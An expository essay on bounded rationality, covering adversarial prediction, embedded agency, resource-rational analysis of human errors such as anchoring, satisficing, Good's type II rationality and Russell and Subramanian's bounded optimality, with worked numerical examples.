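Oesterheld and colleagues think that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice. An adversary would need to know the program, the exact state of the machine and the exact content of any random input, such as a video stream, to predict the draw. They are still reluctant to let a theory of rational choice depend on this, because we can imagine situations where an agent has no independent source of randomness.

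### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

The Simplified Adversarial Offer rewards the opposite of whatever the agent's program does. The same idea shows that no program can learn to predict every pattern that a program can generate. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short proof.

For any program that reads a string of bits and predicts the next one, there is an infinite sequence on which every prediction is wrong. The first bit is the opposite of what the program predicts from the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of what it predicts from the bits before it. The sequence is computable, because another program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each answer.

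For example, suppose the predictor first guesses 0 and after that always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on makes every guess wrong. A better predictor would learn this pattern, but a different sequence would make all of that predictor's guesses wrong.

Legg allowed his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so a faster computer would not help. Guessing at random doesn't help much either, because the generator can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and produce that one, which keeps the predictor's success rate at about 1/2. Legg also proved that a predictor must be about *n* bits long or longer to learn every sequence generated by programs of up to *n* bits. The program that defeats a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a short predictor always fails on some sequence that a short program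 can generate.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an earlier version of the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for learning from experience. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains how an ideal predictor can escape it. This predictor averages the predictions of every computable probability distribution, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. If one of these distributions generates the data, the average will almost certainly converge on the right probabilities. But no program can compute this average, and if one could, the argument would apply to it too.

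### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant trace many of these difficulties to the assumption that an agent stands outside the world it acts on. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, as all real agents are.

Emmy can't hold a complete model of her environment. The model would have to include Emmy herself, and that part alone would take up as much room as she does, leaving none for the rest of the world. Extra memory wouldn't solve this, because the model would have to describe that memory too.

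This rules out a model that contains every detail, but not a short description from which the details follow. Demski and Garrabrant accept that Emmy might know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. She would still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. For example, she couldn't predict her next action by simulating herself, because the simulated Emmy would first have to simulate herself, and so on without end.

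In the standard account of learning, an ideal agent starts with every way the world might be and rules out those that conflict with its observations. This account doesn't fit an agent like Emmy, whose hypotheses may all be false. If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, its credences may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. Even then, its predictions will never be much worse overall than those of any hypothesis to which it initially gave a reasonable credence.

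The same gap appears in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI's behaviour therefore falls outside its own hypotheses. So does an environment that contains a second AIXI.

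Ideal agents can handle self-reference with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random, much as the agent with *q* = 1/2 does. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to define ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and prove that these agents can form consistent predictions of one another. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but consider it seriously limited because the agents still need unlimited computation. Self-reference is therefore a problem for both ideal and finite agents, but only ideal agents can use the known solution.

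### Are these cases too contrived to matter?

Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer "extreme and unrealistic". They chose it for its simplicity, and they argue that strategic interaction has the same features. When two players reason about each other, each faces someone who is trying to predict them and who may gain by proving their expectations wrong.

These problems can arise even when the prediction is imperfect. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses an average of 25 cents. But a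 buyer who follows causal decision theory will buy one. He knows that at least one box contains $3, so he must give at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more, which makes that box worth at least $1.50 to him. If the seller adjusts the amounts, she can make a profit with any accuracy better than chance.

People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

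However, its opponents could have avoided this by choosing their moves with dice. The buyer could also toss a coin to decide which box to buy, and would gain 50 cents on average if the seller couldn't predict the toss. To prevent this, the seller would have to detect that the buyer was randomising and empty the boxes. So the objection is partly right. Situations where somebody benefits from predicting you are common, but few of them leave you without a stable choice, because you can usually randomise.

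Computer programs may face such situations more often than people, because anyone with a program's code can run it in advance. Meulemans and colleagues also note that several AI systems can be copies of the same underlying model. If two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Because they are identical, they will make the same choice. Under classical game theory, they should defect, while the agents Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their own choice as evidence of the other's and cooperate. A copy can predict either choice and then make it without contradiction, so the dispute is about which choice is rational.

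### When there is no best option to miss

Both choices in the Simplified Adversarial Offer are suboptimal for a deterministic agent by the definition used so far, because whichever option the agent picks, the other was worth more. But it would be misleading to say that the agent fell short. The definition assumes that the options' values don't depend on the agent's choice, and here they do. The argument from limited time and memory doesn't cover this case, because it is about agents that fail to find a best option that exists.

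The agent with the $5 and $10 bills falls short because the $10 was available and a simpler program would have taken it. A predictor also falls short on a sequence built to defeat it, because the sequence is fixed once built and another program could predict every bit correctly. If the sequence instead changed to defeat whichever program was predicting it, no program could predict it correctly.

Even when no option is stable, we can compare whole programs by their payoffs. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the best deterministic program picks A. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) applies a similar test to a story popularized by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A woman in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death can predict perfectly whether she will stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in whichever city she chooses. Under causal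 decision theory, whichever city she expects to choose, the other looks safer. But she will die either way, so a policy of staying leaves her $1,000 better off.

Ranking agents by how much they earn can conflict with ranking them by how much they pass up. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem in which an agent picks the first of two options with probability *p*. The first option pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and the second pays *p*/4 more. An agent that always picks the first option earns 3/4 and passes up 1/4, because the second option pays 1. An agent that always picks the second option earns only 1/4 but passes up nothing, because both options pay 1/4. Judging agents by how much they pass up therefore favors the second agent, even though it earns a third as much as the first.

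Earnings are also an imperfect standard. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no decision theory can earn the most in every problem, because someone could set up a problem that pays agents just for using a different theory.

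## Which mistakes finite resources explain

A finite agent will sometimes miss an option that an ideal agent would take, so it shouldn't be surprising that real agents make mistakes. But some mistakes should still be surprising, because limits on time and memory don't explain every mistake.

### How surprising a mistake is

An event is unsurprising to the degree that your account of the agent gave it probability in advance. Suppose you think that a clerk who decides insurance claims gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, and that her errors are independent. The chance that she gets a particular claim wrong is 0.1 per cent. The chance that she gets at least one of 5,000 claims wrong is

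1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3 per cent. It would be more surprising if she made no mistakes at all, because the chance of that is only about 0.7 per cent.

If your account of the clerk is right, you should expect about five errors in 5,000 claims, and the chance of 15 or more is about 0.02 per cent. If she made 15, the fact that everybody makes mistakes wouldn't explain why she made so many.

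These figures change if the errors are correlated. Suppose the claims come in 50 batches of 100, each with its own rules. The clerk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading the rules for a batch, in which case she gets every claim in it wrong. Each claim still has a 0.1 per cent chance of error and the expected number of errors is five. But the chance of at least one error is now only 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and if you find one error, there are at least 99 more. Correlation can also make at least one error more likely. A clerk who made exactly one error in every 1,000 claims would be certain to make five in 5,000. You can't tell from an average error rate alone how surprising a perfect record or a run of errors would be.

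### When a mistake is evidence of a defect

Suppose an agent either is merely finite or also has a specific defect, such as a bug in a program or a rule that a person has misunderstood. In this invented example, the two kinds of agent make errors at the following rates:

| | Errors on hard problems | Errors on easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Merely finite | 5% | 0.1% |
| Defective | 20% | 10% |

You start with odds of 1 to 99 that the agent has the defect, a probability of 1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, an error multiplies these odds by the probability of the error if the agent has the defect, divided by its probability if the agent is merely finite. An error on a hard problem multiplies the starting odds by 20/5 = 4, giving odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4 per cent. An error on an easy problem multiplies the starting odds by 10/0.1 = 100, giving odds of 100 to 99, or a probability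 of about 50 per cent.

The easy error matters because the defect makes it 100 times as likely, not just because it is rare. If defective agents also got only 0.1 per cent of easy problems wrong, the error would be just as surprising, but it would leave the odds of a defect at 1 to 99.

The problems the agent got right also count as evidence. If it makes one error on 20 easy problems, the 19 correct answers bring the probability of the defect down to about 12 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Someone who looks only for mistakes in a long record will see defects in almost any agent.

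Limited memory may fully explain a mistake but not excuse it. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus mention that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and that airline pilots use checklists because human memory is too unreliable when lives are at stake. A pilot who skips the checklist and forgets a step can't defend himself by saying that people forget things, because the checklist was meant to prevent that kind of mistake.

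### What to expect from a finite agent

If an agent's only fault is that it is finite, it should generally make more errors as problems get harder or time gets shorter, and fewer when it can do more computation. In another of the commentaries, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin describe a study of children that shows the effect of difficulty (Luciana and Nelson, 1998). Children aged five to seven did as well as adults on simple versions of a spatial memory task, but as the task became more demanding, the children's performance fell quickly and the adults' did not. Bejjanki and Aslin also report that children of six and seven are as good as adults at combining what they have learned with what they see, if the task is simple enough. This suggests that the children's failures on complex tasks come more from limited resources than from an inability to do the basic computation.

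*Pause before action* reports that adults made more accurate judgements when they had to wait 1 or 2.5 seconds, but their cognitive conflict also increased over time.

Extra computation helps only if the agent uses it well. The agent with the $5 and $10 bills chose worse because it searched longer. Lieder and Griffiths note that a simple rule using the most important information can do better than a complex procedure that uses more information less cleverly.

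Knowing that an agent is finite is not enough to predict the direction or size of its errors, or whether they will repeat. Suppose two shoppers each estimate the total price of 40 items. Alice rounds each price to the nearest pound, and Ben drops the pence, which takes about the same amount of work. If the pence are spread evenly between 0 and 99, Ben's estimate will be about £20 too low. Alice's will usually be within £4 of the true total, and is about as likely to be too high as too low.

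Alice's errors are random, in the sense that they have no consistent direction and tend to cancel out over many shopping trips. Ben's are systematic, because they go the same way on nearly every trip and accumulate. The distinction depends on which cases you group together, because Alice would get the same wrong answer if she added the same 40 prices again by the same method.

Both shoppers make errors because they don't have time to add every penny. But this doesn't explain why Ben's total is so much less accurate than Alice's. He could round to the nearest pound with about the same effort, or add 50p per item at the end. Limited resources are a poor explanation for a systematic error that an agent could remove with so little effort, and a better one when the correction would take a lot of time or memory.

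People's errors do not seem to be mainly random noise. Beck and colleagues (2012), cited by Lieder and Griffiths, argue that the noise measured in neurons is too small to account for how variable and suboptimal human performance is. They propose that the brain uses approximations that produce systematic errors. To predict the direction of those errors, we need to know which approximations it uses.

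### Resource-rational analysis

Resource-rational analysis tries to explain behaviour as the best use of limited computation. A researcher first describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. She then assumes a set of basic mental operations and the resources each one uses, and works out which method built from these operations best balances accuracy against resource use. She compares this method's predictions with what people do. If they differ, she revises her description of the problem or her assumptions about the mind and tries again.

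In simplified form, the best method *h* is the one that maximises

E[*u*(result of *h*)] − E[cost of *h*],

where E stands for the expected value and *u* for utility. The cost includes the time and mental resources that a person can no longer spend on other decisions. Lieder and Griffiths don't suggest that people solve this problem in their heads. They think that evolution and learning have mostly solved it already, and that people use the resulting methods.

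This kind of analysis can predict the direction of an error. People see a nearly vertical line as further from vertical than it is. Vertical lines are common, so someone unsure of the angle should instead guess that the line is closer to vertical than it looks. Wei and Stocker showed that the error people actually make would occur if the brain divided its limited capacity for representing angles in the best way.

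An Edge essay on bounded optimality suggests that expected utility theory may be the wrong standard for judging people who systematically depart from it. Lieder and Griffiths would redefine "cognitive bias" as a departure from the best use of limited resources. Their definition changes which decisions count as biased, but it doesn't make those decisions optimal by the ideal standard.

### Anchoring when time or errors are costly

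The anchoring bias is people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to a number they started from. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then gave their own estimates, which were too close to that number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an anchor and adjust their estimate, but not by enough.

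If stopping early is a sensible way to save time, people should adjust less when delays are penalized more heavily and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Participants saw ten past departure times for a bus, then predicted when a passenger who reached the stop at a given time would depart. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction and later exchanged their points for a small bonus. Every participant completed rounds under four conditions: a loss of 30 points for each second taken, a loss of 10 points for each unit of error, losses for both, and losses for neither.

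In the first experiment, the researchers provided no anchor and estimated it from the participants' answers. They excluded 6 of the 30 participants for misunderstanding the task. On average, the remaining 24 behaved as if they started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41 per cent of the way to the true delay. If the bus was 20 minutes late, the average prediction would be about 12.7 minutes.

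In the second experiment, with 43 participants after exclusions, participants were asked before each prediction whether the passenger would depart before or after a certain time. This anchor was three minutes after either the first or the second scheduled bus. The later anchor raised the average predicted delay from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes.

The table shows how far participants moved from the anchor towards the true delay.

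| | No penalty for errors | Penalty for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Experiment 1, time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Experiment 2, time free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Experiment 2, time costly | 24.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, participants adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were costly. In the second, the average adjustment fell from 37 to 28 per cent when time became costly, and rose from 27 to 38 per cent when errors did. (The paper's text gives 31.2 and 34.2 per cent for the effect of penalising errors, which doesn't match its figures for the four conditions.)

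These percentages don't directly measure how early people stopped thinking. The experimenters drew the actual departure times at random, so even an ideal predictor would have guessed too high when the bus was nearly on time and too low when it was very late. Departure times varied more in some rounds than in others, but the experimenters assigned this variability at random and independently of the costs, so it is unlikely to explain why costs made a difference. The comparison between conditions is therefore better evidence for the theory than the overall size of the bias.

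The results show that people respond to costs in the predicted direction, but not that they respond optimally. When time was costly and errors were free, participants would have earned the most by clicking anywhere as fast as they could. They still moved 20 to 25 per cent of the way to the true delay. Perhaps they valued accuracy for its own sake, but the points scheme doesn't include that motive. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they tested only two levels of each cost, which leaves open whether people adjust their effort gradually, as the theory predicts, or just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

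Other evidence casts doubt on the usual account of anchoring, in which people adjust their estimate away from an anchor and stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues formalized this account in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* and tested it in a preregistered study of people under time pressure. They found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction. This is a problem for the traditional theory, and a less direct one for the resource-rational version, in which people consider a series of small changes to their estimate, in either direction, and accept or reject each one partly at random.

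### Can costs explain any behaviour?

A researcher who can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look optimal. Suppose each second of thought halves a person's expected error, from 16 minutes to 8, then to 4, 2 and 1, and each minute of error costs her 1p. The first four seconds then save her 8p, 4p, 2p and 1p respectively. Stopping after one second is optimal if a second of her time is worth between 4p and 8p, and stopping after three is optimal if it is worth between 1p and 2p.

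This is the main objection to resource-rational analysis, and several commentaries on Lieder and Griffiths's article raise it. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that the method doesn't limit what counts as a constraint. A model of decisions might assume time is scarce, while a model of memory assumes storage is scarce and a model of language assumes speaking takes effort. Bates and colleagues warn that this freedom may lead to "just-so" theorizing. They would use a single constraint for every part of the mind, a limit on how much information it can carry.

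Davis and Marcus go further and argue that if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, the claim that people do their best within their limits is meaningless, because the brain's structure constrains everything it does. They add that some limits aren't fixed. Ordinary people can greatly improve their recall by practicing memory techniques such as the method of loci, in which they imagine placing items along a familiar route. Anyone who replies that the training takes too long to be worthwhile would have to measure that time too.

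Lieder and Griffiths accept much of the objection. They call revising assumptions to fit the data "a double-edged sword", because it can produce models that explain irrational behaviour with constraints that don't exist. Ideally, they say, researchers should measure the constraints independently, for example by testing how fast people process information or how much they can hold in working memory. When this is impossible, researchers should judge a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not designed to fit.

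For example, if the woman who stops to think does so for two seconds, a second of her time must be worth between 2p and 4p. If the cost of errors then doubles, successive seconds of thought save 16p, 8p, 4p and 2p, so she should think for three seconds. If she still thinks for only two, the model is wrong, unless the researcher changes the cost of time again.

One of the discoveries that Lieder and Griffiths describe meets this standard fairly well. In a computer task, people chose between gambles whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. An automatic method searched for the best strategy when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others, and found one that psychologists had not described before. The strategy is to look only at each gamble's payoff for the most likely outcome and choose the first gamble where that payoff is high enough. A later experiment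 confirmed that people use this strategy, specifically in the situations where it is best.

The mind's actual limits are harder to measure independently. Cvetomir Dimov argues that many successful resource-rational models reveal little about them. He explains that progress in measuring those limits has been slow because even a simple task uses many mental processes at once, and their effects are difficult to separate. Julia Haas and Colin Klein add that processes compete for the same resources. Most people can easily remember a three-digit number or do mental arithmetic, but find it difficult to do both together, and studying either task alone would not reveal this. Lieder and Griffiths admit that uncertainty about people's limits can make their models hard to falsify in practice.

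It is also unclear how close to optimal people have to be, and Matteo Colombo points out that until somebody specifies this, we can't call a departure from the best strategy an error. In research on planning that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and their planning steps matched the best strategy about 55 per cent of the time. These figures at least show that people can fall short of the optimum under these models. In simple perceptual tasks, people even collect more information before deciding than is optimal.

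Some mistakes fit the theory badly. Davis and Marcus mention drunk driving and the hundreds of people who have died while taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people can afford to have false beliefs about subjects that rarely affect their important decisions, such as astronomy, but this doesn't explain drunk driving. They also say that people's methods become well adapted only after enough relevant experience. This might explain why someone who has driven home drunk many times without an accident underestimates the danger. But then his mistake comes from a lack of informative experience, and he isn't making the best use of his time and memory.

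Claims about an agent's goals need independent evidence as much as claims about its limits do. In *Resource Rationality* (2023), Icard describes the framework's verdicts as conditional: if this is what it means for things to go well for an agent, and these are the limits on its abilities, then this is the best it can do. The conclusion usually follows mathematically, so the empirical question is whether the assumptions are true. The historians Henry Cowles and Jamie Kreiner, who also commented on Lieder and Griffiths's article, give the example of early medieval Christians who gave land and treasure to monasteries. The donors expected a return in the afterlife, and their generosity could also win them political support, though some of their heirs thought the donations were bad decisions. Centuries of preaching and argument about charity show that people held these goals, so a historian doesn't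 have to invent them to make the donations look rational.

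## Standards a finite agent can meet

No finite agent can always choose as an ideal agent would, so several writers have proposed standards that a finite agent can meet. These standards differ mainly in whether they apply to the choice itself, the thinking that led to it, or the program that did the thinking.

### Satisficing

Simon's satisficing agent sets a minimum acceptable level, which he called an aspiration level, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of a traveller who needs a hotel room for a conference. She books the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and comes with breakfast.

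This saves effort because she ignores a lot of information. A room at $149 is as good to her as one at $1, and a rewards programme makes no difference because she didn't require one. She also turns down every room without breakfast, even one so cheap that she could spend the savings on the best breakfast in town.

How well a satisficing agent does depends on where it sets the level. Suppose that each option is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and that examining an option costs 0.02. If the agent accepts anything worth at least *a*, it examines 1/(1 − *a*) options on average, and the one it takes is worth (1 + *a*)/2 on average. Its average gain is therefore

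(1 + *a*)/2 − 0.02/(1 − *a*).

The agent gains the most when its level *a* is 0.8. It then examines five options on average and gains 0.8. With a level of 0.5 it settles too soon and gains 0.71, and with 0.95 it examines 20 options on average and gains only 0.575.

To find the best aspiration level, the agent has to know how the values are distributed and how much time or effort each look takes, and then solve a further optimization problem. Russell and Subramanian also point out that work on optimal aspiration levels left the rest of the agent's design fixed. The traveller might gain more by sorting the rooms by price than by adjusting her requirements.

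Some philosophers treat satisficing as a standard for choices as well as a method of making them. Michael Slote proposed that an act is right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available. In his example, a woman selling her house asks for a price she considers satisfactory, although she could get more with no extra delay or uncertainty. Thorstad replies that she has no good reason to turn down the extra money, since she could at least give it to charity. This seems right, because the usual argument for satisficing is that finding something better takes effort, and the woman could get more without any extra effort.

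### Counting the cost of thinking

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary expected utility maximisation, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt had suggested a similar idea in 1964, the "optimally imperfect decision", in which the agent refines its calculation until the cost of refining it further equals the expected benefit.

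Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, puts the idea into symbols. An agent wants to choose *X* to make its payoff Π(*X*) large, but finding the best *X* would be too expensive. It therefore spends an amount of effort *T*, at a cost of *C* per unit, and ends up with a choice *X*(*T*) that tends to get closer to the best as *T* grows. The optimal effort is the *T* that maximises

E[Π(*X*(*T*))] − *C* × *T*.

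The agent thinks until it finds the best choice if thinking uses no resources, and falls back on a rule of thumb if thinking uses a great many. Resource-rational analysis uses a formula of the same form to explain behaviour.

The formula treats effort as a single quantity, but an agent also has to choose which computations to do. Good discussed a chess program that decides which positions to examine before it moves. As Russell and Subramanian interpret him, a type II rational program examines the series of positions that leads it to the best move it could find in the time available. This standard is extremely demanding. To factor 82,717, the best series of computations is the single multiplication 181 × 457, but an agent can't know to start there unless it already knows the answer. Russell and Subramanian allow that Good may have meant something less demanding, such as a design that generally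 keeps the time and effort of deliberation low.

### From acts to programs

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four notions of rationality:

| Notion | What the agent does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Maximises expected utility at every instant | Choosing takes time |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually returns the choice that was best when it started thinking | The answer may come too late |
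| Metalevel rationality | Carries out the best combination of computations and action for each decision | Finding that combination takes time too |
| Bounded optimality | Runs the best program that its machine can run | Somebody has to find the program |

A chess program that always finds the right move, but far too late, is calculatively rational. Metalevel rationality is a name for one interpretation of Good's type II rationality.

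Bounded optimality has a precise definition. Let *M* be a machine, L(*M*) the set of all programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability *p*(*E*). Let V(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the utility of everything that happens when *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. The value of the program is its average over the environments,

V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × V(*l*, *M*, *E*),

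and an agent is bounded optimal if its program is

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all *l* in L(*M*),

where "argmax" means the program for which the value is highest.

The definition doesn't need a separate term for thinking time, because a program that thinks for too long misses the opportunity or runs down its own clock in a game, and the outcome has lower utility.

Perfect rationality means maximising the same quantity over every possible way of matching actions to observations, including those that no program could carry out in time. Russell and Subramanian restrict the choice to programs because an agent's actions and its computations both come from its program, which is what a designer controls. This restriction guarantees that at least one program meets the standard. For example, at most 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs can fit in 8 megabytes of program memory.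 Because that number is finite, at least one of those programs must have the best expected score in chess tournaments.

Judging the program as a whole also removes the need to justify each computation separately. A bounded-optimal program may examine a useless position in one game because the rule that led it to do so wins more games overall.

The best program depends on the environment. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three procedures for making a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and gives a decision worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The agent should run the 7-second procedure if it knows it has 10 seconds, and the 5-second one if it knows it has 6.

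Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must then act on the best decision it has. The 7-second procedure finishes only 30 per cent of the time, so on its own it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 if it falls later. That sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program built from the three procedures is worth more.

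Russell and Subramanian applied the same method to a model of a mail-sorting machine that must read each address and sort the letter before the next one arrives. They assumed that larger neural networks take longer and read more accurately. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, a well-chosen sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. They calculated this figure from an assumed accuracy curve rather than measuring it on a real machine.

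Limits on memory can change which program is best, and two players with limited memory may do better in a game than two with unlimited resources. When two unlimited players play a prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman proved that two limited players can reach an almost fully cooperative equilibrium if the number of memory states each can be in grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

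The weakness of bounded optimality is that we can rarely tell whether an agent meets it. V counts the time the program spends running, but not the time someone spends looking for the program. Russell and Subramanian found optimal programs for simple machines that run fixed procedures in order, but they did not claim to know the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

### Allowing for a faster machine

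Bounded optimality also rules out a program that wastes one step in a thousand, even if its basic method is the best available. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms.

Let V*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the worst result that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that

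V*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V*(*l*′, *M*, *n*) for every program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

where *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast. In other words, a faster computer would be enough to make the program at least as good as any rival in the worst case, except perhaps in simple environments. A second version of the definition gives the machine *k* times as much memory instead.

This weaker standard allows a single program to handle any deadline. Suppose we have good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 seconds and so on. The combined program runs them in that order and keeps the best decision so far. If the deadline falls at 6 seconds, the 8-second program is at least as good as one designed for 6 seconds, and the combined program finishes it after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds of work. A machine four times as fast does 24 seconds' worth of work in 6 seconds, so it finishes in time.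 The same reasoning works for any deadline of at least 1 second, because the total work is always less than four times the time available.

The definition sets no upper limit on the constant *k*. A program that needs a machine a billion times as fast as the agent's still qualifies, although it may be useless on the agent's machine. Russell and Subramanian accept this and say they would be satisfied with a qualifying program unless *k* were enormous.

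### Deciding from a few samples

A simple example, based on *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), shows how the best program can make poor individual choices. The paper examines how long people should think before deciding.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is right. Its credences imply a probability of 0.7 that the first option is right, but the agent can't access this number directly. It can only sample, each time imagining one way things might be and seeing which option would be right in that case. Each sample favours the first option with probability 0.7. The agent draws a fixed number of samples and chooses the option that most of them favour.

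If *q* is the probability that the majority favours the first option, the agent chooses correctly with probability

*q* × 0.7 + (1 − *q*) × 0.3.

With one sample, *q* is 0.7 and the agent is right with probability 0.58. With three samples, *q* is 0.784 and the agent's probability of being right rises to 0.614. An ideal agent always picks the first option and is right with probability 0.7.

Now suppose each sample takes 1 second and the agent also needs time to act on each choice. The table shows how many correct choices it makes per hour.

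| Samples | Probability of being right | Acting takes 10 seconds | Acting takes 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 0.5 | 180.0 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 189.8 | 40.9 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 169.9 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 152.3 | 41.5 |
| Ideal agent, no time to think | 0.7 | 252.0 | 50.4 |

When acting takes 10 seconds, the agent should draw one sample. It will then pick the worse option 30 per cent of the time, but if it thought for longer, it would make fewer correct choices per hour. When acting takes 50 seconds, a few more seconds of thought make less difference to the total time, and three samples are best.

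The best number of samples also depends on how much the agent loses from a mistake. If it lost as much from a wrong choice as it earned from a right one, five samples would be best even when acting takes 10 seconds.

Vul and colleagues did not fix the probability at 0.7. They assumed that the agent doesn't know how clear-cut each decision will be, and averaged over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1. Extra samples then help less on average, because they are worth most at about 0.7. When the probability is close to 0.5, no amount of sampling helps much, and when it is close to 1, one sample is nearly always enough. If a mistake costs as much as a correct choice earns, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If mistakes cost nothing, the agent should guess at random until acting takes a few times as long as sampling. (The paper gives the threshold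 as 2, but its formula gives 3. One sample is right two-thirds of the time on average, and ⅔ ÷ 4 equals ½ ÷ 3.)

The results were similar when the agent could stop as soon as one option was far enough ahead. With up to 32 options, one sample was still best over a wide range of resource use per sample, although the best number rose as high as 75 when each sample used very few resources.

These calculations could explain a pattern seen in experiments. When one of two outcomes occurs 70 per cent of the time, people would do best to predict it every time, but many predict it on only about 70 per cent of trials. An agent that draws one sample per decision would do the same. If people choose how much to sample, they should sample more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues used people's choices in 25 earlier studies to estimate how many samples they were drawing per decision. The estimates tended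 to be higher in studies with higher stakes (correlation 0.61, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This supports the theory, but nobody observed the samples directly, and the studies differed in other ways that could have affected people's choices.

The theory also assumes that an agent can quickly draw samples from the right credences, but in general it can't. Dagum and Luby's theorem about random sampling implies that, given their assumption about complexity, no efficient method can do this for every Bayesian network. Deciding from one sample doesn't help an agent if a good sample takes years to draw.

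### Deciding how long to think

Somebody had to work out that one sample was best. If the agent does this itself, it has less time for making choices. Suppose it spends an hour on the calculation in the case where acting takes 10 seconds. It gives up about 180 correct guesses during that hour and gains about 9.8 correct choices in each later hour, so it makes up the loss after about 18 hours. But the agent can't know this before it has done the calculation, so it first has to decide whether the calculation is likely to be worthwhile, which also takes thought.

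Conlisk describes the regress problem by writing P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem of how much effort to spend on P. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which creates a further problem F(F(P)), and so on without end. An agent that can't find the best solution to P has no obvious way to find the best solution to F(P), which is often more complicated. Conlisk concludes that the regress seems to prevent economists from explaining all behaviour as optimisation. At some level the agent has to rely on something else, such as habit, learning or intuition.

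For practical purposes, Conlisk advises modeling a problem, P, and the problem of how much effort to put into solving it, F(P), and ignoring the higher-order problems. He admits that this may be no more than a convenient compromise. An agent might learn the right amount of effort from experience instead of calculating it, but only if it faces a long series of problems that all call for the same amount. The problems would also have to stay hard enough that thinking about them is still a burden, and the agent would have to settle on the right amount.

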